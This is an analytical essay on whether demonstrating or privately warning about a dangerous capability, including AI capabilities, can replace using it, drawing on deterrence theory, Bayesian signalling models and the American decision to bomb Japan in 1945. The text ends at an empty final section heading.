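# Can Demonstration or Private Warning Replace Use in Signalling AI Capabilities?

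## Why a rival does not simply believe a claim of dangerous capability

Capability signalling is an attempt by one actor, usually a state, to convince another that it can do something. Political scientists study it as part of deterrence and crisis bargaining. An actor with a dangerous new capability can use it, which here means only causing real harm with it to the rival or another adversary. It can instead stage a demonstration, which shows that the capability works without harming the party it wants to convince. Or it can send a private warning, a confidential message that it has the capability and may use it. A government or company whose AI system can break into a rival's networks faces the same choice as a state with a new bomb.

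Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the usual example of a deterrent revealed too late. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks it with nuclear weapons. Washington does not know about the machine, so it does not restrain a rogue American general from ordering an attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals the machine only after the order has been given. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, objects that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point to another line in the same scene, in which General Turgidson does not believe the ambassador and calls the news a communist trick.

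The Strangelove problem troubled real planners too. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study for the United States Air Force, Lewis (1989) argued that a covert capability deters nobody until the adversary knows something of its nature. The one exception Lewis allowed was a cautious enemy that respects American technology, which may fear weapons it has never heard of. Worse, the better Washington hid its best weapons, the more Moscow might overrate its chances in a war. Telling the rival would solve this only if the rival believed it, and Turgidson's reaction is more reasonable than the film makes it look.

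### Being able and being willing

Turgidson doubts that the machine exists. This is a doubt about capability, which is what an actor could do to a rival, whether or not it would. A rival may also accept that a weapon exists but doubt that its owner would ever fire it. That is a doubt about resolve, which is how willing an actor is to carry out its threats.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks the streets of London without being arrested because he carries a charge on his body and keeps his hand on the detonator. The police know he could blow himself up along with anyone who arrests him, but he insists that he is safe only because they also believe he would do it. Schelling raises the same issue about American troops.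 Nobody doubted that they were available to defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France.

Slantchev writes in *Military Threats* that a threat has to persuade the opponent that violence is likely enough, and make fighting unpleasant enough relative to the concession. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the capability exists, *p* the chance that its owner would use it on a rival that refuses, *h* the harm it would do, and *c* what the rival would lose by yielding. If yielding brings complete safety, the rival should yield when *q* × *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. With a harm of 100, a concession worth 10 and an even chance that the owner would use the capability, the rival should yield once it thinks the capability is more than 20 per cent likely to exist.

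It is a large assumption that yielding would make the rival completely safe. Schelling insists that every coercive threat needs an accompanying assurance, because "One more step and I shoot" does not restrain someone who expects to be shot anyway. Suppose the rival puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent if it refuses and 40 per cent if it yields. If it values avoiding the harm at 100, the reduction of ten percentage points is worth at most 10. Even a rival certain that the weapon works would then have no reason to make a concession worth 10.

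A state that plans to take what it wants by force does not need to convince its rival of its capabilities. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts brute force, which works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, with coercion, which works through the victim's own decision. For coercion to work, the victim has to anticipate the harm and be able to avoid it by giving way. Secrecy therefore suits a state that plans to seize something, but hampers one that wants its rival to hand it over or leave it alone.

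Deterrence means keeping a rival from starting something, while compellence, Schelling's term, means making the rival do something, such as withdraw from a territory or halt a programme. A threatener can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, without a deadline, because the rival has to make the first move. To compel, the threatener has to move first and set a deadline, since otherwise the rival can put off compliance for ever. It also has to explain how much compliance will satisfy it, because "Go back" leaves open how far, whereas "Stop where you are" is clear enough. Assurances are harder to give too. A rival that stays out of the minefield can see every day that the threatener is keeping its promise, but a rival that retreats a mile has little except the threatener's past record as evidence that it won't have to retreat another.

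Compellence also creates pressure to use a capability. Schelling argues that the threatener often has to begin an action to commit itself to it, and to keep up the punishment until the other side gives way. A demonstration can therefore support "do not attack us" more easily than "dismantle what you have built".

### Why talk is cheap

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when they could settle on the same terms and avoid the costs of war. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is sure it will win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. No deal is possible once the two sides'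 estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4.

Two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so on Fearon's account conflicting estimates must come from private information, such as the quality of an army, a war plan or a weapon nobody else has seen. Both sides would gain by pooling what they know, but they do not because each has a motive to misrepresent it. A government may win a better bargain by exaggerating its strength. Strong states also have reasons to hide their strength, because revealing it may spoil their own first strike or help the enemy prepare.

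Fearon works through the consequence in a small model. State A can seize as much of a disputed good as it likes, and state B then either accepts the loss or fights. A does not know how strong B is or how much B minds fighting. Before A moves, B may make any statement it pleases. If a tough statement led A to seize less, every kind of B, weak or strong, would make one, and A would learn nothing from it. So unless A chooses how much to seize at random, it seizes exactly what it would have seized had B kept silent, and the risk of war is the same. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because making it is no harder or riskier for a bluffer than for an honest speaker. Fearon notes, however, that parties that meet often enough in similar disputes can build reputations worth protecting, and that cheap talk does carry information in some other bargaining models.

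The July crisis of 1914 shows a state discounting a true warning about resolve. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Berlin was ready to explain the warning as bluster before it arrived, and could have explained a bluff the same way.

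Fearon's other main case, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, concerns capability and so bears more directly on secret weapons. The tsar's government refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because it thought Japan was far too weak to attack. Most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if the attack began at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, because Japanese intelligence knew the Russian position in the region well and the Japanese government knew how much a decade of reform had improved its untested army. But Japan faced the basic problem of revealing a secret capability. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon says that the theory of why states conceal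 their strength had yet to be worked out.

Besides private information, Fearon finds one other cause of war persuasive, the commitment problem. States that fully agree about their relative strength may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to AI, and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Convincing a rival of a dangerous capability can therefore provoke a war as well as prevent one.

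### Paying for credibility

If words alone carry no information, an honest sender can use a costly signal, which is an act too burdensome for a bluffer to copy. Fearon lists five common kinds: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and risking political damage at home if an announcement proves false.

Two years later, Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) sorted such acts by when the sender bears the loss. A leader who sinks costs bears it at the outset, whatever happens next, as when a government pays to mobilise an army. A leader who ties their own hands bears it later, and only if they fail to follow through. The standard example is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a known commitment.

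Sinking costs works because senders differ in how much they want the prize. If a signal costs 30, a government that values the disputed territory at 50 may send it, but one that values the territory at 20 will not, so a rival that sees the signal can conclude that it faces the first kind. Tying hands works because senders differ in what they expect to do. A leader who intends to retreat has more to fear from making a public promise than one who intends to fight.

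Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, since the money is spent and the army is now more likely to win. Bluffing is possible in his model, though not in models with either mechanism alone. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types: instalment costs, such as the future upkeep of a foreign base, and reducible costs, which the sender has already incurred but can offset by carrying out the threat. In his experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

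Most of this work is about resolve and applies poorly to capability. Spending a billion dollars on a pure gesture may show that a government cares greatly about a dispute, but it does not show that the government has a secret weapon. A government without one may care just as much and have a greater need to be believed. Tying hands works somewhat better. A leader who publicly promises to use a weapon that does not exist will suffer if the rival calls the bluff, and so has a reason to stay silent that an honest leader lacks. But the bluffer suffers only if somebody tests the claim, so a leader who expects no test can still take the risk.

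### Evidence in place of cost

According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, the political scientist contrasted signals of intention, which an actor can send easily, with indices of expected behaviour, which are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. He applied this distinction to deterrence and bargaining in the nuclear age.

For capability, the second half of that definition is the useful one. A state that cannot build an atomic bomb cannot produce an atomic explosion, however much it spends, so an explosion is convincing even if it involves little sacrifice by a state that has the bomb. Evidence can therefore make a claim of capability credible, as accepting losses does for a claim of resolve. A state cannot show comparable evidence of its resolve, because resolve concerns a decision it has not yet made. Schelling observes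 that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came.

A rival may doubt even direct evidence of a capability. It has to rule out other explanations for what it sees, such as a staged film or help from an ally, and Jervis studied how actors manipulate indices. One success under conditions the demonstrator chose is also weak evidence that a weapon will work against the rival's defences. Close access to a state's forces can be more informative than a dramatic demonstration. In 1904 the British judged Japan's strength more accurately than other Europeans did, and Fearon attributes this to their recent alliance with Japan, which had given them a closer view of its forces.

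An actor that wants a rival to believe in its capability therefore has four broad options, listed below roughly in order of how convincing they are and how much they reveal.

| Option | What the rival has to go on | What the sender exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public claim | The sender's word, and any reputation staked on it | The existence of the capability, to everyone |
| Private warning | The sender's word, and any evidence that comes with it | The existence of the capability and that evidence, to one recipient |
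| Demonstration | An effect that a pretender could not produce | The effect, and often clues to the method |
| Use | The same effect against a real adversary, and proof of willingness | The effect and clues to the method; the sender also risks retaliation and a wider war |

A private warning without evidence may deserve less belief than a public claim, because the sender has staked nothing in front of an audience. Evidence makes the warning more credible. Green and Long expect an adversary to disbelieve a state that merely says it can, for instance, disable the adversary's missiles. They also warn that proof may let the adversary develop countermeasures, which would end both the capability's military value and its deterrent value.

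Use comes last because it settles doubts that the other options leave open. Fearon thinks states sometimes fight for this reason, as when a rising power seeks a war to show that it is stronger than others realise because no announcement would persuade them. War also shows that a state is willing to use its capability. After a successful demonstration, the rival knows what the sender can do but still has to guess whether the sender would do it.

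## The argument that showing can replace using

Schelling thinks the power to hurt works best when its owner holds it in reserve. He regrets that owners often show this power by using some of it. One of his examples comes from Xenophon, a Greek soldier who served under a Persian leader in Asia Minor. The leader burned a group of villages to the ground, then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the people there that their villages would be next unless they came down and submitted. He wanted to frighten the other tribes, so anything else that frightened them as much would have worked as well.

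The argument that showing can replace using starts from this observation. It has four premises:

1. The rival acts on what it believes about the capability.
2. A demonstration or a private warning can create the belief that use would create.
3. Showing the capability leaves enough of it intact.
4. Belief in the capability is enough to change the rival's conduct.

If all four are true, an owner who wants to use a capability only to convince a rival has no need to use it.

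Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on coercion in 1959 and used a bank robbery as an example. Casselman quotes his account in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. An elderly woman in New York passed a teller a note saying she had a glass of acid and two men in the room, and would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money. The teller saw about ninety customers and a water glass of colourless liquid on his ledge. He gave her $3,420.

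The teller did not know what was in the glass, so he acted on what he thought might be in it. A more sceptical teller might have wanted proof, and the woman could have let a few drops fall on the counter. Acid would have marked the counter without hurting anyone, and she would still have had nearly a full glass to throw. But the drops would not have shown that she was ready to throw acid in front of ninety witnesses. She would also have lost much more by giving proof if her threat had depended on a secret way into the vault, because the bank would have blocked it as soon as she proved that it existed.

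### What counts as substitution

A demonstration replaces use if it brings the rival to its point of decision, the strength of belief at which yielding becomes the rival's better choice. By this definition, a demonstration need not be as convincing as use. It can leave the rival with serious doubts, as long as they are not enough to justify refusing. The premise that showing can create the same belief as use is therefore stronger than the argument needs.

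The definition also excludes some apparently bloodless successes. Schelling treats the American victory at Mexico City in 1847 as a case of violence successfully withheld. The Americans did not have to say what they could do to the city, because the Mexican government had already seen them shell the people of Vera Cruz for days. The attack on Vera Cruz had convinced the government of the danger to Mexico City, so the case does not count as replacing use.

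Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use "substitute" more loosely. Their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on a formal model of crisis bargaining to explain when a state should reveal a secret weapon. One reason they give is "reveal to substitute", in which a state shows that it is stronger than its rival thought and the rival backs down without a war. For this to work, the state must have a large military advantage, and its rival must notice the new weapon and read it as evidence of that advantage. In their Taiwan scenarios, however, revealing the weapon mostly replaces a more direct display of force, such as sending aircraft carriers and bombers. Because this replaces one kind of showing with another, it gives little evidence that showing can replace an actual attack.

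### How a signal changes belief

A rival that sees a signal should ask how likely a capable actor was to send it, and how likely a bluffer was. Bayes' theorem turns the two answers into a new belief:

**odds after the signal = odds before it × (chance of the signal from a capable actor ÷ chance of it from a bluffer)**

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* gives the same rule for any two competing hypotheses.

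The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how persuasive the signal is. If the ratio is 1, a bluffer was just as likely to send the signal, so it should not change the observer's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. For a secret weapon, the main competing hypothesis is a bluff, so a dull display that a bluffer could not stage is more persuasive than a spectacular one that is easy to fake.

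Unsupported claims have ratios close to 1. Suppose that in a given crisis, 50 per cent of capable actors and 40 per cent of actors without the capability would make the same private claim. The ratio is then only 1.25. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model this difficulty in cyber deterrence. Their defender can signal its ability to retaliate only through talk that requires no sacrifice and that the attacker cannot check.

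Silence is also weak evidence. On the same figures, 50 per cent of capable actors and 60 per cent of the others would say nothing, so an observer who thought an actor 20 per cent likely to be capable would lower that estimate only to about 17 per cent after silence. In Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), a strong state may choose not to signal its strength, so its rival cannot treat the lack of a costly signal as proof of weakness.

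The odds before the signal matter as much as the ratio, and they depend partly on events outside the sender's control. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States because Russia's poor performance in Ukraine has lowered other states' estimates of its strength. A state whose reputation has fallen needs stronger evidence to convince its rival to the same degree.

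### When belief is enough to make the rival yield

The inequality given earlier for when a rival should yield assumed that yielding would make it safe. Without that assumption the rule needs another term, and it is easier to follow with new letters:

- *p* is the rival's belief that the capability exists.
- *D* is the harm the owner threatens.
- *r* is the chance that a capable owner would use the capability if the rival refuses.
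- *a* is the chance that it would use the capability even if the rival complies.
- *C* is the cost of complying.

A rival that refuses can expect to lose *p* × *r* × *D*. One that complies loses *C* for certain and can expect to lose a further *p* × *a* × *D*. Complying is the better choice when refusing would cost more, which gives the yielding rule:

***p* × *D* × (*r* − *a*) > *C***

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, make a similar comparison in words. A rational target considers how likely the challenger is to carry out its threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to hold back if the target gives in. The paper focuses mainly on whether the challenger will refrain from making further demands. *C* does not include that risk unless the rival counts its fear of further demands as part of what it would lose by giving in.

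The rule is related to Ellsberg's "critical risk", the probability of punishment above which a victim should comply. Casselman calculates it for the bank teller with made-up values. The teller loses 20 if he hands over the money, 100 if he has acid thrown in his face and nothing if he resists successfully, so he should comply if he thinks the chance of punishment is above one in five. Ellsberg's single probability combines the chance that there is acid in the glass and the chance that the woman will throw it, which the yielding rule separates as *p* and *r*.

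*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published version of one of the lectures, is mostly about willingness. It lists four ways to make a threat plausible: irrevocably binding oneself to carry it out, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. None of them would help a robber whose victim thinks the glass holds water, because that victim doubts the robber's ability to carry out the threat.

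### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a dangerous capability. The rival would lose 50 if the state used the capability, and 30 by complying with the state's demand. To isolate the role of belief, suppose the state would certainly use the capability if the rival refused (*r* = 1) and certainly would not if the rival complied (*a* = 0). The rival should then comply when *p* × 50 is greater than 30, so when its belief *p* is above 60 per cent.

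If the state makes a private claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.31 and the belief rises to 24 per cent. The expected harm is about 12, so the rival refuses.

Now suppose the state stages a demonstration. A capable state would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and a bluffer could fake it 10 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 9. The odds rise to 2.25, and the rival's belief that the state is capable rises to 69 per cent. The expected harm is now 34.6, and the rival complies. Actual use might have a ratio of 95, if a capable state would succeed 95 per cent of the time and a bluffer could produce the same effect only 1 per cent of the time. The rival's belief would then be 96 per cent, but the state would gain nothing from the extra certainty, because the demonstration is already enough to make the rival comply.

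The result changes if the demonstration teaches the rival how to protect itself. Suppose the rival learns enough to cut the harm from 50 to 40. It still believes in the capability as strongly as before, but the expected harm falls to 27.7 and it refuses. If use taught the rival just as much, the expected harm after use would be 38.4 and the rival would comply. The last row of the table adds a case in which use teaches the rival more.

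| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Rival's belief | Harm still possible | Expected harm | Does the rival comply at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private claim | 1.25 | 24% | 50 | 11.9 | No |
| Demonstration that gives nothing away | 9 | 69% | 50 | 34.6 | Yes |
| Demonstration that helps the rival protect itself | 9 | 69% | 40 | 27.7 | No |
| Use that helps the rival as much | 95 | 96% | 40 | 38.4 | Yes |
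| Use that helps the rival more | 95 | 96% | 30 | 28.8 | No |

Whether a demonstration works depends on both how convincing it is and how much harm it preserves. When the harm is 50, any signal with a ratio above 6 is enough to make the rival comply. When it is 40, the rival has to be more than 75 per cent sure before it complies, so the signal needs a ratio above 12. The demonstration in the example works as long as the harm stays above about 43, while use, which is more convincing, works as long as it stays above about 31.

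This greater tolerance is the strongest argument for use in the example, but it holds only if use reveals no more than a demonstration does, which is doubtful. A victim can examine the damage, whereas the audience at a demonstration sees only what the demonstrator allows. The owner also cannot threaten harm already done, so *D* after use includes only the harm the owner could still do. If a demonstration left 45 of the harm intact and use left 30, the demonstration would succeed and use would fail.

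The rival's starting belief can also reverse the results. A rival that began at 10 per cent would be only 50 per cent sure after the demonstration and would refuse even if it had learned nothing about defence. One that began at 55 per cent would comply after the private claim. A private claim can therefore be enough against a rival that is already close to complying, though it would also work for a bluffer.

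### What the model leaves out

The yielding rule covers only the rival's choice. In the fourth row of the table, use makes the rival yield, but the rule leaves out the people killed and the retaliation that use may provoke. An owner whose demonstration has failed may do better to accept the refusal than to use the capability. Another owner may value the capability mainly for a future war, and so might reject a demonstration even if it would make the rival comply. Jensen and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who saw little point in revealing new weapons in peacetime because their value lay in their impact in wartime.

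An owner can also ask for less. The example fixes the demand at 30, but Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* lets the coercer choose its size and finds that larger demands bring a greater risk of war. The demonstration that left an expected harm of 27.7 failed to win a concession worth 30 but would have won one worth 25.

The loss from revealing a capability may itself be persuasive, although the example treats persuasiveness and loss as separate. In Reich's *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, a strong state shows its strength by deliberately making itself less effective in battle, which it can do because it fights better with a handicap than a weak state does. Giving away part of a capability might likewise persuade a rival that the owner has plenty left. This would not help an owner whose only advantage was the secret it revealed.

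The rival's estimates of the payoffs are also subjective, which is why Ellsberg thought successful blackmail was an art and not a matter of logic. A government that fears humiliation may set *C* far higher than an outsider would, and the owner has to guess that figure before deciding how much to show. Setting *r* at 1 and *a* at 0 also favours the owner, since any doubt about its willingness to strike or to hold back raises the level of belief it needs to create.

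Finally, the rival in the model can only comply or refuse, so a stronger belief never hurts the owner, but a real rival can also attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Guest (2026) warns that other states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat, even if the systems they fear are not technically possible.

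## Demonstration, and the hard case of the atomic bomb in 1945

In 1953 the American strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, divided military demonstrations into shows of intention and shows of capability. A government shows an intention when it sends its fleet towards a disputed coast, and a capability when it lets foreigners watch a new bomber fly. Brodie thought that shows of intention often carry political risks that shows of capability usually avoid. But a show of capability may reveal something the state would rather keep secret.

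Scholars have written less about shows of capability. Montgomery (2019) observes in *Signals of strength* that scholars usually assume states hide their strength, advertise it only for prestige, or use displays to communicate their interests and resolve. But outsiders find military power hard to judge, so a state may have to demonstrate a capability before its enemies fear it or its allies rely on it.

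Brodie called the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki perhaps the greatest military demonstration of recent times. The United States had only those two bombs, with a third almost ready, and he argued that it dropped them more to make an impression on Japan than to add to the physical damage. By that test, the burning of the villages in Xenophon's story was a demonstration too. But both bombs killed people in the country they were meant to convince, so they count as use. American officials considered and rejected a demonstration that might have replaced them.

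### Choosing what to show

For most of the nineteenth century, governments hid almost nothing about their weapons. Engineering journals printed cross-sections of new naval guns, and in the 1870s the arms maker Krupp invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to the German government's testing ground. Brodie shows that observers could have excellent evidence that a weapon worked and still fail to see how much it mattered. By 1851 the Prussians had adopted the needle-gun, a rifle that soldiers could reload lying down. Austrian troops fought beside them against Denmark in 1864 and had ample opportunity to see the rifle in use. Austria did not adopt it, and two years later it helped the Prussians crush the Austrians at Sadowa.

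Governments had once displayed new weapons automatically, but by the First World War they automatically kept them secret. Brodie proposed rules for making exceptions. Under his rules, a state should almost never reveal a device that the enemy could soon counter, however useful in battle. It can more safely reveal a weapon that greatly increases its power and resists countermeasures, such as an atomic bomb or a long-range rocket. Green and Long examine the same trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020).

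Brodie allowed two unlikely exceptions. A defender might reveal a secret device to shake an attacker's hope of a quick victory and so delay the war. An aggressor might reveal one to win an immediate concession, before the victim had time to build a defence. He thought Britain was right not to reveal its search radar to the Luftwaffe before the Battle of Britain, because the news would not have made the difference between war and peace.

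Brodie argued that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. A rival that already knows this learns little more of value unless it gets blueprints, detailed photographs or an account of how to make the weapon. He ridiculed the security officials who forbade American officers to mention radar long after they knew that the enemy was using it.

The history of American stealth aircraft supports his view. According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), the trade press reported in 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for designs of an aircraft that could escape radar. The defence secretary confirmed in 1980 that the United States was developing the technology. Yet in 1985 American intelligence still expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. The Soviet Union knew the technology existed but could not quickly counter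 it.

Brodie also thought that a weapon makes a stronger impression, and that its owner loses less by revealing it, once the owner has it in large numbers. A fleet shows what a state could do in a war, while a prototype shows only that the state can build the weapon. This gives a weak state a reason to exaggerate its numbers. At the Soviet Aviation Day parade in 1955, according to Mahnken, the air force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers so as to suggest that it had many more. The parade was accurate evidence that the Soviet Union could build the bombers, but it misled spectators about how many had been built.

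The effect of a demonstration also depends on the rival's situation. Brodie expected that a bomber able to carry atomic bombs deep into the Soviet Union would alarm its leaders far more than a revolutionary American submarine, which they could hope to copy and which would be more useful to them than to the United States. He also warned that a weapon meant to frighten an opponent might frighten allies, or the demonstrator's own citizens, even more.

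Mahnken says a state considering a demonstration should ask how much the rival thinks the weapon matters, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what expense the rival can find a counter, and how soon the state can make its own next move. But his aim is often to make the rival waste money. His examples are the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, which the Soviet Union developed at great expense to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. The American displays persuaded Moscow to arm itself. That is a success in an arms race, but not what a state wants when it is trying to make a rival give way.

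### Reaching the people who decide

Lewis asked whether the United States could halt a crisis by suddenly unveiling a secret weapon, and concluded that this would seldom, if ever, be worth the cost. He set four requirements for such a weapon:

1. It must be so unlike anything the enemy knows that the enemy could not have predicted it.
2. It must be startling enough to rattle the enemy's leaders.
3. The secret must be secure, or the enemy may already have prepared a counter.
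4. Planners must be able to predict with confidence how the enemy will react.

Lewis thought the atomic bomb was probably the only weapon in modern history to come close to this standard. Most new weapons only make an existing task easier, so the enemy's existing defences still help. For example, if the Soviet Union could not shoot down stealthy attack aircraft, it could put more effort into bombing their airfields and dispersing its own forces.

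He also gave three reasons why even a spectacular revelation might not stop a crisis. Crises usually have political causes, which a change in the military balance does not remove. A rival that does back down will start work on a countermeasure or a copy, so the crisis may return on worse terms. And the people who understand the revelation seldom make the decision.

In one of his examples, the United States drops sonar buoys over every deployed Soviet submarine at once to prove that it can find them anywhere. The commander of the submarine fleet, an air force general and a political adviser would each draw a different conclusion from such a breakthrough. Their reports would pass up through departments that compete for money by routinely describing enemy weapons as alarming. Leaders who have learned to discount such reports may discount a true one. The *p* in the yielding rule is the leader's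 belief, which may be far lower than that of the leader's best engineers.

Lewis tested the idea on the strongest weapon he could find, imagining that Britain had borrowed a few American atomic bombs before the Munich conference of 1938. In his scenario, hints about secret weapons do not stop Hitler. The British consider explaining the physics, but German scientists probably know enough of it to be unimpressed. Revealing the solution to an engineering problem might give Germany what it lacks to build its own bomb. An explosion in some remote place would be more striking, but it might fail, and even a success would not show that Britain could deliver a bomb in combat. It might also suggest that Britain was afraid to hit a real target. With each objection, the planners move towards a more violent demonstration, until they are discussing which German target to bomb.

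Lewis invented this story, so it is not evidence of how Hitler would have reacted. But American officials faced several of the same objections in 1945.

### The proposal of June 1945

By early June 1945 Germany had surrendered, but Japan was still fighting and nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb. A committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Glenn Seaborg and Leo Szilard, considered the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan. It recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves.

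The committee's argument was mainly about the years after the war. It expected other countries to learn to build atomic bombs, and thought only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. The United States had special reason to want one, because so much of its population and industry was packed into a few metropolitan areas. But other countries would find it hard to trust America's wish to abolish such weapons if it had prepared one in secret and used it without warning. The committee thought this loss of trust might outweigh the military advantage of surprise and the American lives that a sudden attack would save. After a demonstration, the United States could tell the world that it had held such a weapon and had chosen not to use it. The committee did not rule out bombing Japan later, after an ultimatum and with the approval of the other allies and the American public.

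The demonstration was therefore aimed less at Tokyo than at the governments that would have to sign the agreement. It was meant to show them what the United States could do and to reassure them that it could hold back.

The scientists had trouble getting a hearing. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Manhattan Project's authorities were so outraged that they inked out some sentences in every copy, including the original.

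### Why Washington refused

The Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists, advised Stimson on how to use the bomb. The Nuclear Museum lists the planners' options, which ranged from a demonstration before observers to an attack on a city without warning. Stimson asked the committee's Scientific Panel for its view of the Franck proposal. The panel's members were the physicists Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer.

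The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June in its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," the panel wrote, and it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the new weapon beforehand, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) notes. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel. The committee's advice was to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

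Franck's committee had asked how to make a post-war agreement possible, while the panel mainly asked how to end the war. The panel's members knew the weapon well, so their conclusion deserves attention. But it depended on a guess about how Japanese leaders would react, and the members disclaimed any special competence in the political and military problems that atomic power created.

Participants later gave four practical reasons for the refusal, one of which was the fear of a dud. Stimson wrote in 1947 that nothing would have damaged the effort to obtain a surrender more than a warning or demonstration followed by a failure. On the invented figures from the earlier example, a bluffer is nine times as likely to fail as a capable state, so a failure would cut the rival's belief that the state is capable from 20 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

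The danger of a dud was real. The first test, on 16 July in New Mexico, came more than three weeks after the committee's decision and used a plutonium device on a tower. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a different design, and the Americans had never exploded one before. A dud would have wasted a bomb either way, but Japan would have been waiting to see it work only if the Americans had announced a demonstration.

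Stimson's second reason was that the United States had no bombs to waste. On Brodie's figures, a demonstration in early August would have used half the stock, leaving one bomb to threaten Japan with until the third was ready. In the yielding rule, the demonstration would have raised *p* but reduced *D*, the harm the United States could still threaten in the near future.

A third worry was that the Japanese would interfere. If the Americans announced the time and place of an explosion in Japan, Japanese aircraft might attack the bomber. James Byrnes, who sat on the Interim Committee and became secretary of state in July, feared that the Japanese would move American prisoners into the area. This was a good objection to a demonstration over Japan, but it hardly applied to one on the barren island that Franck's committee had suggested.

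The last reason was that a demonstration might not have convinced Japan. Compton recalled that nobody could suggest a harmless demonstration convincing enough to be likely to stop the war. Japanese observers might have suspected a trick, or Japan's generals might have ignored their report. Physicists among the observers could have checked for a trick by measuring the blast and its radioactivity, but they would have had much more difficulty persuading the generals, for the reasons Lewis gives.

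### Two vague warnings at Potsdam

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China warned Japan in a declaration from the Potsdam conference, which demanded surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention a new weapon. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo and dozens of other cities, so the Allies could have made the same threat without an atomic bomb. The declaration therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gave Japan almost no reason to believe the bomb existed.

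Two days earlier, President Truman had privately hinted to Stalin about the bomb. The Interim Committee had advised Truman to tell the Soviets during the conference that America had a new type of weapon and was preparing it for use against Japan, according to a history from OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Truman recalled telling Stalin casually that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He wrote that Stalin showed no special interest and said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese.

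Stalin's calm was misleading. Brodie notes that the Russians had already learned of the bomb through their own channels, and Lewis notes that Stalin pretended to be unimpressed by it until the Soviet Union had bombs too. Truman could not tell from Stalin's reply whether he had understood, believed or cared about the message. A recipient that wants to hide its fear can look like one that does not believe the message. This may tempt the sender to reveal more than it needs to.

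### What Hiroshima left unproved

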